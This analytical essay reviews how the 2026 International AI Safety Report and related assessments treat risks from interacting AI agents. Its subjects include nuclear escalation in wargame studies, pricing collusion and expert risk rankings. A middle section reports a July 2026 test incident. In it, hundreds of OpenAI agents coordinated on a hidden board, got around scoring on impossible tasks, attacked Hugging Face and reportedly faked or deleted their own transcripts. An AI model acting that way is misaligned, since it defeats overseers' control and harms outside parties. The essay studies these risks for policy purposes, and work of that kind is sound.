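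Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95% of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In the 268 cases where Payne could see the opponent's next move after a nuclear-level action, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

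This is closer to escalation in the full sense, since most nuclear moves failed to make the other side retreat. Deadlines also had a large effect. In games without one, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of those games, because its opponents had learned to expect restraint. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of other features of the scenarios.

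The rules of the game probably account for some of the aggression. Accidents could only make an action more aggressive, and they caused two of the three all-out wars. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents, about 7% of all choices, and objects that Payne's totals include them, though Payne does disclose the cause of the two wars. He also told the models that one of the leaders was unpredictable, so some recklessness came from the role. Every game had a winner, even those that ended in a nuclear strike, whereas a real leader would have much less reason to expect to win that way.

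Press accounts made the results look more uniform than they are. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) uses the 95% figure for threats. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, report that tactical nuclear use also occurred in 95% of games. This can be consistent with Payne's lower figures for each model, because a game counts if either side uses a tactical nuclear weapon. Readers who saw only the 95% figure could easily have confused threats with attacks.

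### What a simulated crisis can show

According to the blog post *The Models Learned Escalation From Us* (2026), Panda and Reddie's main objection is that wargames are meant to study the players' judgement rather than their moves, and a model's output cannot replace that judgement. There is almost no real-world data on nuclear war, so strategists use wargames to see how people think under pressure.

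This is a good reason not to use Payne's games to predict what presidents would do, but a weaker reason to ignore them when asking what AI models would do. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a later study, also says its main aim is not to claim that models mirror human decision-makers or states. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is handing missile silos to a chatbot but models already advise human strategists. If rival governments both rely on such advice, the models' tendencies matter even though people make the final decisions.

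The instability of models' answers is a bigger problem for these studies. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models many variations of 151 expert-written scenarios and asked each model every question five times. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Rivera and colleagues did ten runs per condition, and Payne ran a single game for each pair of models in each scenario. These samples are small for behaviour that varies this much, and one of Payne's games might well have ended differently if he had run it again.

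Jensen and colleagues asked single questions, so their models had no opponent. Comparing their results with Payne's gives a rough idea of what changes when models play a whole game. In answer to single questions, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and GPT-5.2 was one of those models. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had an independent 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon in each turn, it would do so in

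$$1 - 0.98^{16} \approx 28\%$$

of the games. GPT-5.2 did so in 64%. Without a deadline its rate was only 17%, so the excess comes entirely from games with deadlines.

Adding pressure to the wording of a question had much less effect. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear threats or use about 4 percentage points more often. Losing to an opponent as time runs out seems to affect a model more than reading that the situation is serious. But the two studies differ in too many ways to show whether the opponent matters or only the deadline. Running Payne's game with one side following a fixed script would help separate the two.

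### Reasons to leave this work out, and how good they are

Bengio and colleagues could only use research that existed when they were writing, and much of the evidence above came later.

| Work | Subject | Earliest full edition that could have cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues | Pricing by two agents | January 2025 |
| *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* | Dividing up markets | January 2025 |
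| Rivera and colleagues | Crises between eight nations | January 2025 |
| *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* | Pricing by more than two agents | Next edition |
| Payne | Nuclear crises between two models | Next edition |
| Jensen and colleagues | Single questions on nuclear policy | Next edition |

There are also reasons to leave out the three works that were available. All three are simulations. Rivera and colleagues describe theirs as a proof of concept, and Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out many real-world complexities. High prices without secrecy might not count as collusion under the glossary's definition. Scope is another reason, since competition authorities already deal with cartels, the interim report left lethal autonomous weapons to other international forums, and the 2026 edition has no section on military uses of AI. Reporting nuclear strikes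 by imaginary nations in a review for policymakers could also have led to headlines like those about Payne's study.

Fish and colleagues' study shouldn't be left out of the table of documented reliability issues for being a simulation, because Bengio and colleagues' only example of a failure between agents, Piatti and colleagues' fishing lake, is also a simulation. Both studies put copies of a language model in a simplified economic setting, and Fish and colleagues ran more repetitions per condition.

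Little of this evidence falls outside the Report's scope, though scope is a better argument for omitting it. The agents that Fish and colleagues tested ran on GPT-4, a general-purpose model, and nobody had designed them to fix prices. A model that advises officials in a crisis is not an autonomous weapon. The collusion finding would have taken up only one sentence: "In laboratory markets, pairs of language-model agents have kept prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude."

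Leaving out escalation is easier to defend. In 2025 the main experiment gave little evidence that the models provoked each other, and its scoring had obvious weaknesses. A sentence on it would have needed so many qualifications that a policymaker might have learned little. Still, Bengio and colleagues could have mentioned escalation next to collusion as a concern with limited evidence, as they did with correlated failure.

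The 2026 edition also cites a paper (reference 641) on the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. American share prices fell sharply that day and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour, while automated trading programs reacted to one another at high speed. The Report cites the paper only as an example of a high-stakes setting where agents might work, alongside energy management and scientific research, in a sentence about how much harm an autonomous agent could do without human intervention. The next subsection, on multi-agent systems, has no example from a real market.

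Trading programs are not general-purpose AI, but the crash shows a spiral of sales and falling prices that doesn't depend on how the programs work inside. The 2024 interim report left this spiral out of its banking scenario, though a source already in the reference list could have filled the gap.

### Hundreds of agents act together, July 2026

The most important new evidence on collusion came from a safety test in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but many of them set up a shared message board and carried out an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and reported its findings in *Brief independent investigation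 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

About 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. About 700 of them took part in the activity against Hugging Face. They shared tools and discoveries, split large problems into smaller ones and gave each other assignments, often passing parts of their own assignments on to others. One agent became a major coordinator, and nine of the 30 agents whose records the investigators sampled had received work that originated with it.

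Many of the agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible and looked for ways around the automated scoring. The agents did not start out trying to attack anyone. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes a security specialist who says that researchers had assigned about 200 tasks that really were impossible. Agents had also left notes for each other during training in May, and found a new way to communicate after OpenAI closed an earlier one.

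This is collusion in Hammond and colleagues' sense, because the agents cooperated in a way that harmed others and defeated the safeguard of isolating them from each other. It also meets the test that a single system could not have caused the harm in essentially the same way. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the agents pursued goals they could not have achieved individually.

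In the July incident, hundreds of agents organised themselves against the wishes of the people who ran them, with real consequences for another company. The agents were in a test that used reduced safeguards, so the February edition's statement that there is little evidence of such failures in deployed systems still holds. Its separate statement that evidence on collusion is limited doesn't mention deployment, and is now out of date.

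The incident also weakens the edition's reassurance about loss of control, because that reassurance considered one system at a time. In July, no single agent had to do everything, and the group kept going for days. OpenAI contained the agents, so this was still far from an irreversible loss of control.

The evidence comes from only one company's agents in one unusual setting, and the investigators were on site for only six days. Impossible tasks gave the agents an unusually strong reason to look for a way around the rules. All the agents worked for the same operator and had much the same goal, so the incident provides no evidence about pricing agents with rival owners or about escalation between states. It also can't show how often agents would cooperate like this in ordinary use.

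The most practical lesson for policymakers is about monitoring agents' exchanges, which the 2026 edition lists among its mitigations. In July, agents communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not set up for that purpose, and TechCentral.ie reports that agents worked out how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. Monitoring would therefore have to cover channels that nobody intended agents to use, and investigators would need records that the agents cannot change.

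## How other expert assessments of 2025 and 2026 treated the same risks

Three assessments from the summer of 2026, which drew on similar evidence, help show whether a page on interacting agents is unusually short. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 specialists rated 24 risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out what more than 100 contributors from 13 countries thought scientists should study next. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives guidance on interacting agents and received funding from the Australian government.

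| Assessment | Purpose | Place of interacting agents | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 edition | Review of evidence | Parts of a section on reliability | 345 words |
| Saeri and colleagues | Ranking of expert opinion | One of 24 risks | A 38-word definition, plus ratings |
| Casper and Mindermann | Research agenda, with a companion report on managing agents | A subsection, a paragraph on testing and one of ten principles | 1,200 words |
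| Reid and colleagues | Guidance for organisations, policymakers and researchers | The whole document | 90 pages |

These four assessments are not independent, because some of the same people worked on them. Bengio sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, and Stephen Clare, who co-wrote the 2026 edition, contributed to the Consensus. Casper is also a contributing author of the expert ranking, and Saeri gave detailed comments on the Australian guidance. Some of the agreement among the four may come from their writers reading and advising each other.

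### An expert ranking from late 2025

The ranking is the fairest comparison because the experts answered between September and November 2025, while the 2026 edition's writers were finishing their review of the evidence. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The 24 risks came from an existing list that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks.

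One of the 24 risks is "multi-agent risks". The definition covers harms from agents' incentives, which can lead to conflict or collusion, and harms from the structure of a multi-agent system, such as cascading failures, selection pressures, security weaknesses and a lack of shared information and trust. It doesn't name miscoordination or escalation. The list places the risk under AI system safety, failures and limitations, which is close to the Report's category of malfunctions. The 2026 edition's placement of these risks under malfunctions is therefore a common choice, though it fits conflict between agents with different owners poorly.

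Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Multi-agent risks were rated by 109 experts (40%), the ninth-highest number on the list and more than for cyberattacks and weapons (84) or the concentration of power (80). Expertise was self-reported, and some of the 109 may know agents well without having studied how they interact. Still, it would be hard to argue that the subject was too obscure for a general assessment.

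For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm for the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. If $p_k$ is the probability an expert gave to level $k$, the expected severity is

$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \, p_k.$$

These are the five risks with the highest averages if nobody adds new safeguards:

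| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Multi-agent risks are not among them, so their average was no higher than 3.44. Saeri and colleagues also asked about a future in which companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. In that case, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. Multi-agent risks were not among the five, so their chance was put at between 5% and 10%.

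Missing the top five is only weak evidence that a risk is minor. The five averages differ by 0.05 points, so the sixth risk could be almost level with them. Risks with similar averages can also differ greatly in the worst case. False information scores only 0.05 below cyberattacks and weapons, but its chance of catastrophe is about 8 percentage points lower. Multi-agent risks were also outside the top five when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most. The fifth-ranked risk on that question was picked by 21.6% of experts.

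The absolute numbers are less trustworthy than the ranking. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who rate their own field may be especially worried about it. A 5% chance of catastrophe is also less startling than it sounds because the threshold can be met by financial losses alone. For example, a spiral of sales between trading agents that cost investors $100 billion would count even if no one died.

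A fixed list of risks also creates a problem for multi-agent risk, because one incident can fit several entries. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could count as a case of multi-agent risk, dangerous capabilities, misaligned goals or weak security. Saeri and colleagues accept that their risks overlap and that the list forced the risks into separate labels. If experts counted cases like this under "dangerous capabilities", their rating for multi-agent risks covers only the remaining cases. But experts who rated both could also have counted the same scenario twice, so it isn't clear whether the overlap raised or lowered the rating.

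The ranking also adds to the 2026 edition's warning that liability for failures between agents may be hard to assign. Saeri and colleagues point to a disagreement over whether the companies that supply computing power share responsibility for multi-agent risks. Better records would not settle it, because the answer depends on how one weighs direct against distant causes, which is a question of values.

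### A research agenda that separates teams from rivals

The Singapore Consensus came out in July 2026, after a meeting in Singapore in May. Casper and Mindermann call it a complement to the International AI Safety Report and use the same definition of general-purpose AI. Its subsection on interaction between agents is about 240 words long, nearly twice as long as the one in the Report's 2026 edition.

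That subsection first distinguishes agents by whom they serve. Agents that all work for one user need to delegate safely, communicate reliably and keep one agent's failure from causing others to fail. Agents that work for different users, such as financial traders, need to be able to cooperate without being easy to exploit. They also need to obey the law and avoid miscoordination, conflict and collusion, three failures for which Casper and Mindermann cite Hammond and colleagues. The 2026 edition lists the same three, but its only worked example is a team with a single operator.

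According to Casper and Mindermann, developers don't currently train language-model agents to deal with competing or hostile agents. Older research has produced methods for this, but nobody has yet transferred them to the most advanced systems. Bengio and colleagues describe nearly the same gap when they say it is unclear whether older results apply. They present it in their review as a reason for caution, while Casper and Mindermann include it in their research agenda as a problem to work on.

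The Consensus's paragraph on red-teaming (trying to make a system misbehave before others do) says that a system that is safe in simple tests can fail among other agents, a point missing from the 2026 edition's subsection on multi-agent systems. Its only support is a hypothetical self-driving car that copes with human drivers but not with other self-driving cars, and the Consensus elsewhere puts self-driving cars outside its scope. Casper and Mindermann also write that such failures are hard to demonstrate in laboratories. That is odd, because Piatti and colleagues' lake and Fish and colleagues' pricing agents are laboratory demonstrations. It is harder to show that a laboratory result will carry over to agents in real use.

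The agenda also has two pages, out of about 40 in the main report, on infrastructure and institutions for AI agents. Besides identity credentials and communication standards, they cover reputation systems, mediation and contracts between agents. The 2026 edition's section on reliability lacks remedies of this kind. In the earlier lake example, where an extra tonne brings an agent 10 and costs it 6, a contract with a penalty of more than 4 per extra tonne would make the extra tonne unprofitable.

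Casper and Mindermann also treat loss of control slightly more broadly than the 2026 edition, which allows for several AI systems in its definition but then discusses them one at a time. They note that loss-of-control scenarios could involve anything from one system to many, and they warn that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems that developers use to oversee other AI systems. Like Bengio and colleagues, however, they don't mention there that an overseer could collude with the system it checks.

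### "Multi-agent stability" and compounding errors

The companion report to the Singapore Consensus sets out ten principles for managing agents. The sixth, multi-agent stability, is a system's ability to withstand failures that arise from interaction between agents and that safeguards on single agents can't fully prevent. It takes up three of the report's 30 or so pages. Under this principle, developers should work out how errors spread, accumulate and recur through shared components, and organisations that use agents should test them together even if each one has passed its own tests.

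Some of the practices are concrete. Anthropic, for example, limits how many levels deep its managed agents can delegate and how many can run at once. Limiting the depth helps even if the agents themselves don't improve. If every error causes two more at the next level, one mistake leads to 32 errors at the fifth level of delegation, but only 4 if delegation stops at the second.

The companion's introduction warns that errors can "propagate, compound and amplify through agent interactions". It takes this claim from the 2026 edition and closely follows its wording, so the warning is not additional evidence that errors amplify. The principle rests mostly on guidance from governments, standards bodies and companies in several countries. A Chinese standards committee, for example, lists false statements that spread from agent to agent, deadlock between conflicting agents, and overloaded resources.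 This guidance shows wide agreement that the problem deserves attention, but not how often it occurs. The companion also cites some newer testing, including work by Microsoft on large groups of agents, which found that malicious instructions and false information can spread through a network of agents.

The Consensus cites Hammond and colleagues' classification at least six times, compared with four in the 2026 edition, and uses more of its content. Besides the three failures, it covers their arguments that commercial secrecy hinders joint tests and that security tests usually assume a human attacker.

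Even so, interacting agents are not prominent in the summary. The three research priorities it highlights are misuse, models that anyone can download, and AI systems that resist oversight. It lists multi-agent stability as one of ten principles and describes practice around multi-agent systems as still immature. The companion also leaves out agents that work exactly as engineered and effectively pursue misaligned goals. Some of the hardest cases of conflict and collusion come close to that description, because the agents have not malfunctioned.

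### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues' 2025 work, which the 2026 edition cites on correlated failure, assumed that one organisation controls all the agents. Their new guidance, published on 10 August 2026, drops that assumption and sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | It can act on the whole system alone |
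| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment | Nobody controls the whole, and misaligned incentives cause new failures |
| Open environments | No central authority | Failures appear across whole populations of agents |

The literature-review agents in the 2026 edition belong to the first tier. Two sellers' pricing agents on one online marketplace would belong to the second, and assistants that book restaurant tables across the open internet would belong to the third. Most of the 2026 edition's advice, such as further training and sandboxes, suits the first tier, where someone has the authority to apply it. Errors can propagate at any tier, but conflict and collusion between owners mostly begin at the second, for which the 2026 edition offers much less advice.

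In the July incident, OpenAI had first-tier authority over all the agents involved but still didn't notice for days what they were doing. An organisation can't assume that it is safe from collusion just because it owns every agent.

Reid and colleagues worry about failures such as agents hiding messages in ordinary-looking text to evade monitoring, communication drifting into forms people can't read, and oversight becoming overloaded before anyone can step in. At the largest scale, populations of agents could copy themselves, take over shared infrastructure or gain collective abilities that no single agent has and nobody approved. The group that attacked Hugging Face is a fairly good example of such collective abilities.

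Reid and colleagues use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without making any claim about intent. Unlike the 2026 glossary's definition, their usage doesn't require secrecy.

Reid and colleagues say their guidance covers only agents built on language models, and selects risks according to current evidence instead of listing them all. It identifies gaps in coordination for policymakers but makes no policy recommendations. It doesn't directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents, or failures where a person breaks the agreed rules. A cartel that two companies deliberately ran through their agents would therefore seem to fall outside it, as it does outside the 2026 edition's section on reliability. Reid and colleagues also acknowledge gaps in the evidence on failure modes, and note that some oversight methods depend on features of today's models that may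 not last.

Their introduction cites the 2026 edition as international scientific consensus that interactions between agents bring further risks. Much longer work can evidently rely on a few sentences in a government-backed review for authority, so it is important to get those sentences right.

### Why a page can be enough for one purpose and not another

An honest review of evidence gives little space to a claim that researchers have not established well. For a research agenda, that lack of evidence is a reason to include the subject. A ranking collects judgements, so it defines and scores every risk on its list, however much evidence there is.

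Guidance needs less certainty than a review because it supports decisions that organisations have to make anyway. Suppose a limit on delegation costs a company $2,000, and would prevent a failure that costs $1 million. The limit is worth having if the probability $p$ of that failure satisfies

$$p > \frac{2{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.2\%.$$

The company only needs to judge whether the probability is above 0.2%, but a reviewer who had to state the probability might find no sound basis for any number. So 90 pages of guidance and one page of review could reflect the same view of the risk.

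The 2026 edition expresses a typical level of certainty about these risks. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence limited, Casper and Mindermann call the possible risks of agents that meet on the web poorly understood, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge gaps. The edition also gives the subject little prominence, as other assessments do. In late 2025 the experts in the ranking placed multi-agent risks outside the top five, and months later the Singapore Consensus left them out of its three highlighted priorities.

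The 2026 edition explains little about these risks. The Singapore Consensus covers them at greater length, partly because it has a different purpose and partly because it could draw on five more months of evidence. Its most useful additions are that tests of single agents can miss failures between them, that competing agents need different safeguards from cooperating ones, and that loss of control could involve many systems. Neither purpose nor timing explains why the 2026 edition lacks these points, since each takes a sentence or two and none needed evidence from 2026. Hammond and colleagues had already set out the first two in February 2025.

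## Whether cooperative AI researchers changed the framing

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list miscoordination, conflict and collusion in the same order as Hammond and colleagues, and cite them for the list. Researchers in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can cooperate well and how their cooperation fails, therefore had some effect on the Report. They may have persuaded the writers to treat interacting agents as a different kind of problem, or they may only have supplied names for a subject the writers would have covered anyway.

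### The Foundation and its 44 authors

The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research and training in this field. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) reports that the foundation awarded £657,000 in new grants in 2024, chose 16 PhD fellows from 150 applicants and ran a contest that attracted 878 submissions. The classification was the foundation's first technical report.

The 44 authors fall into five groups, ordered by the approximate size of their contribution. Lewis Hammond, the Foundation's research director, is the lead author, followed by 6 organisers, 12 major contributors, 12 minor contributors and 13 advisers. Seven gave Google DeepMind as an affiliation, and others worked at Anthropic and Meta. According to a note on the first page, authorship does not mean endorsement of every claim. Any one sentence may therefore have the support of fewer than 44 people, and a co-author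 who later advised on the Report did not necessarily want the whole classification in it.

Hammond and colleagues wanted more attention for the subject. They call the risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied", partly because few groups of advanced agents were in use and partly because single agents already posed enough unsolved problems. In its announcement, the Cooperative AI Foundation said it hoped to give policymakers a basis for dealing with these systems. Tilli reports that the foundation had already pressed for attention to multi-agent risks in the consultation on the EU's code of practice for AI. She doesn't mention the International AI Safety Report, but her account stops at the end of 2024, too early to cover any work on the 2026 edition.

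### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues also describe seven risk factors that can lead to the three failures. These factors are largely independent of the agents' goals. For example, private information can cause miscoordination between agents with the same goal and conflict between agents with different goals.

Information asymmetries, the first factor, are differences in what agents know. Suppose a buyer's agent can make one offer for an item worth 100 to its user. The seller's cost is either 50 or 90, with equal probability, and only the seller's agent knows which. An offer of 50 succeeds half the time and an offer of 90 always succeeds, so the buyer's agent can expect to gain

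$$\tfrac{1}{2}(100 - 50) = 25 \quad \text{or} \quad 100 - 90 = 10.$$

It offers 50. Half the time the sale falls through, even though neither agent has malfunctioned and a price of 95 would have left both better off.

A network effect occurs when a small change in the agents, or in the links between them, changes the behaviour of the whole group. Examples include error propagation and correlated failure.

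Selection pressures come from the way people train agents and choose which to keep. Suppose 1% of firms use an aggressive bargaining agent, and it does well enough that the ratio of aggressive agents to others grows by 20% with each round of updates. After 26 rounds, most of the agents are aggressive, though no firm set out to make the market more hostile.

Destabilising dynamics include feedback loops. If one seller's program always sets its price at $a$ times its rival's, and the rival's program sets its own at $b$ times the first seller's, each full round multiplies both prices by $ab$, so they rise without limit whenever $ab > 1$. Slightly undercutting a rival and charging a premium are both ordinary strategies, but with $a = 0.99$ and $b = 1.2$ the combination raises prices by about 19% a round. The two programs that raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million were in a loop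 of this kind.

The fifth factor is commitment and trust. Agents that cannot make binding commitments may miss deals that would help both sides. The ability to make them also creates risks, because agents may use it for threats and extortion or get stuck with a commitment that turns out to be a mistake.

Emergent agency occurs when a group of agents has goals or capabilities that its members lack individually. Multi-agent security covers attacks that use several agents or spread through them, such as splitting a harmful task between a capable model with safeguards and a weaker model without them.

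### What the 2026 edition took up

Hammond and colleagues list 25 more specific problems under the seven factors. Section 2.2.1 of Bengio and colleagues' report covers two of them, error propagation and correlated failure, which are both network effects. A third, the vulnerability of individual agents to attack, overlaps with the report's box on prompt injection, but the box doesn't cover agents attacking each other. Section 2.2.1 does not discuss the other factors as causes of failure between agents.

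The report touches on some of the missing factors elsewhere. The classification lists deception under information asymmetries, and the report's section on loss of control describes a game-playing AI that excused its silence by telling another player it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Bengio and colleagues use this as evidence that AI systems might deceive the people who oversee them. The classification also covers deception between agents that are bargaining with each other.

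The omission that matters most for framing is what Hammond and colleagues call "Alignment is Not Enough", the point that agents that serve their owners faithfully can still end up in conflict, as in the restaurant-booking example. A reader who accepted this would not rely mainly on making each agent more reliable, which is the main approach in section 2.2.1.

### Traces of the classification in the text

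The wording is good evidence that the writers used the classification. They also cite Cemri and colleagues' study of failing agent teams in the sentence that names the three failures, but they use none of that study's labels. Their glossary entry for miscoordination also follows the classification closely.

The evidence that cooperative AI researchers changed the framing is strongest for collusion, which might well have been missing without Hammond and colleagues. The report's writers cite no experiment that is mainly about collusion, and when they list it among the evidence gaps, their only source is Hammond and colleagues' classification. The edition would probably have covered error propagation anyway, since five other works support that claim. It would probably also have covered the failure to manage shared resources, since that claim rests on Piatti and colleagues' fishing experiment.

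There are also shared references. Three of the works that Hammond and colleagues cite in their first few pages appear in section 2.2.1 for much the same points:

- a 2024 review by Camacho and colleagues, on the use of AI in energy management
- Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection*, on errors that spread between agents
- a 2019 theoretical paper on blame, on who is responsible when several agents are involved

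The review of AI in the energy sector is the most telling, because a writer who wanted a source on that subject had a great many to choose from. Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh the match:

$$\frac{P(\text{used} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{independent} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{used})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{independent})} \times \frac{P(\text{used})}{P(\text{independent})}$$

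If a writer working from the classification would cite this review one time in five, and a writer working independently would cite it one time in a hundred, the match multiplies the odds that the writer worked from the classification by 20. These numbers are guesses, but any plausible guesses would give a large ratio. The sentences on energy and responsibility don't cite the classification, so it probably influenced more of the section than the citations to it show.

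However, the writers also used the classification as a general reference on agents. Four of the five citations of it in section 2.2.1 concern interaction, but the fifth supports the claim that an agent's failures can do harm without human action, which is equally true of an agent working alone.

### Six co-authors on the contributor lists

Six of the 44 authors appear among the contributors to the 2026 edition.

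| Role in the classification | Number of people | Also named in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Lead author | 1 | Lewis Hammond (informal reviewer) |
| Organisers | 6 | Alan Chan and Chandler Smith (informal reviewers) |
| Major contributors | 12 | None |
| Minor contributors | 12 | None |
| Advisers | 13 | Vincent Conitzer (senior adviser), Atoosa Kasirzadeh (writing group), Adam Gleave (informal reviewer) |

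The people who did most of the work on the classification had the least formal roles in the 2026 edition. Conitzer and Kasirzadeh had more formal roles, but they were in the last of the five author groups.

None of the 44 is listed as a contributor to the January 2025 edition, which Bengio also chaired. But that edition does not list informal reviewers, so only Conitzer's and Kasirzadeh's roles can be compared. Conitzer was the only newcomer among the 24 senior advisers in 2026. The other 23 had advised on the first edition, and nine advisers from that edition had left. Kasirzadeh's arrival was less unusual, because half of the 24 people in the writing group were new.

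The organisers may have brought in cooperative AI researchers who then added interacting agents, or the decision to cover the subject may have come first. Outside specialists read early drafts, so writers who had already decided to cover failures between agents would naturally have asked Hammond to check the passage. The organisers may also have chosen Conitzer because they already thought the subject important, or for unrelated reasons. The list of informal reviewers has 71 names, including economists and specialists in persuasion, and doesn't show who read which section.

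The citations add a little to the evidence from the contributor list. Chan co-wrote five of the 27 works cited in the passages on interacting agents, more than anyone else. But apart from the classification, these cover identifying agents, monitoring them and investigating incidents, measures that would be useful even if agents never cooperated or competed. Kasirzadeh co-wrote three works cited in section 2.2.1, one of them in the same sentence as the energy review. That is consistent with her having worked on the sentence, but the contributor list doesn't match writers to sections, and other writers could have chosen the same papers.

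The Foundation is not among the civil society organisations that reviewed the 2026 edition, but it may have had contact with the writers, since Hammond and Smith both gave it as an affiliation in the classification. The list of informal reviewers also includes Allan Dafoe, lead author of a 2021 article in *Nature* that made the case for cooperative AI as a field. Bengio and colleagues cite that article, but only as one of six sources for the statement that agents interact while pursuing shared or individual goals.

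### Other reasons for the change

Each explanation for the new passages leads to different expectations about what they should contain.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the 2026 edition contains |
|---|---|---|
| The writers drew on the classification | Its three terms and some of its sources | Both |
| Its authors won more priority for the subject | A section of its own, collusion experiments, a place in the executive summary | None of these |
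| Companies released more agents | Examples from products, emphasis on teams with one operator | Both |
| Longstanding advisers promoted the subject | Coverage in January 2025, use of established theory | No section in 2025; theory used mainly for definitions |
| The Gradient Institute shaped the passages | Shared models and tools, one organisation in control | One sentence citing its work |

The passages probably exist because commercial agents have spread. Bengio and colleagues write that commercial and research interest in agents had greatly increased since January 2025, and they mention new products such as ChatGPT Agent. Their only worked example of a multi-agent system comes from an Anthropic engineering post. The subsection's terms "coordination failures" and "conflict" are close to those of the classification, but the example uses a software engineer's terms, with a "lead agent" that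 assigns work to "subagents".

But new products don't explain the choice of terms, and they don't guarantee that the risks will be covered. The First Key Update of October 2025 described groups of agents only as a technical advance, though its scope was narrower than that of the full reports.

Nick Jennings and Gopal Ramchurn, specialists in multi-agent systems, had also been advising the Report for longer than Conitzer. They were senior advisers for both editions and had co-written a 2004 review of trust in multi-agent systems. Their presence alone can't explain the change, because the first edition had no section on interacting agents. They could have raised the subject both times and found the writers more receptive once agents had become common. If so, their own work had little effect on the result. The 2026 edition cites their review as an example of earlier research that may not apply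 to modern agents. Its section 2.2.1 doesn't discuss trust between agents, although Hammond and colleagues made it part of one of their seven factors.

Bernhard Schölkopf, another senior adviser for both editions, co-wrote the fishing study with Piatti. The study is prominent and fits the subject, which is enough to explain why the writers chose it for their table, though Schölkopf's connection might also explain why they chose it over an experiment on pricing.

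The clearest public statement from anyone involved comes from the Gradient Institute. It says in its *2025 Impact Report* that the organisers invited it to contribute to the 2026 edition, and that it provided "substantial input" and reviewed several full drafts. The institute doesn't say which parts its input concerned, and it had an interest in describing its role favourably because an impact report is partly addressed to funders. It had also reviewed the first edition, but it didn't publish its own work on risks between agents until August 2025, in time for the second.

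That work seems to have had little effect on the text. The 2026 edition cites it once, for correlated failure, but Hammond and colleagues had already listed that problem, so the idea may not have come from the institute. The institute's guidance and the edition's literature-review example both have one organisation in control, but the Anthropic post is enough to explain that.

The spread of agents best explains why the writers covered interaction, and the classification best explains how they named the failures. These explanations are compatible, because writers who needed to describe a newly common kind of system would look for an existing scheme, and one was available. Casper and Mindermann took the same three failures from the same source for the Singapore Consensus, which makes it more likely that this source would have been influential even if none of its authors had been on the contributor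 lists.

### New terms in an old section

The 2026 edition clearly adopted the terms of cooperative AI research, but it gave risks from interacting agents little more priority, adding only about a page on them and leaving them out of the executive summary.

The framing changed even less. Hammond and colleagues begin with the agents' incentives, whereas Bengio and colleagues begin with reliability. Section 2.2.1 of the January 2025 edition was already called "Reliability issues", so Bengio and colleagues put the new terms into an existing section, where conflicts of interest between the agents' owners are hard to see.

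Reviewers from cooperative AI could have asked for more and been turned down, since the writers had the final say. The published text would be the same if they had never asked.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has since continued to describe the subject as neglected. Its *New Memo*, based on a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says that current governance and risk management frameworks can't cope with the risks that arise when different organisations' systems interact. The memo criticises frameworks for managing AI rather than the report's 2026 edition, but it concerns agents with different owners, which that edition covers least.

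### What the public record can't settle

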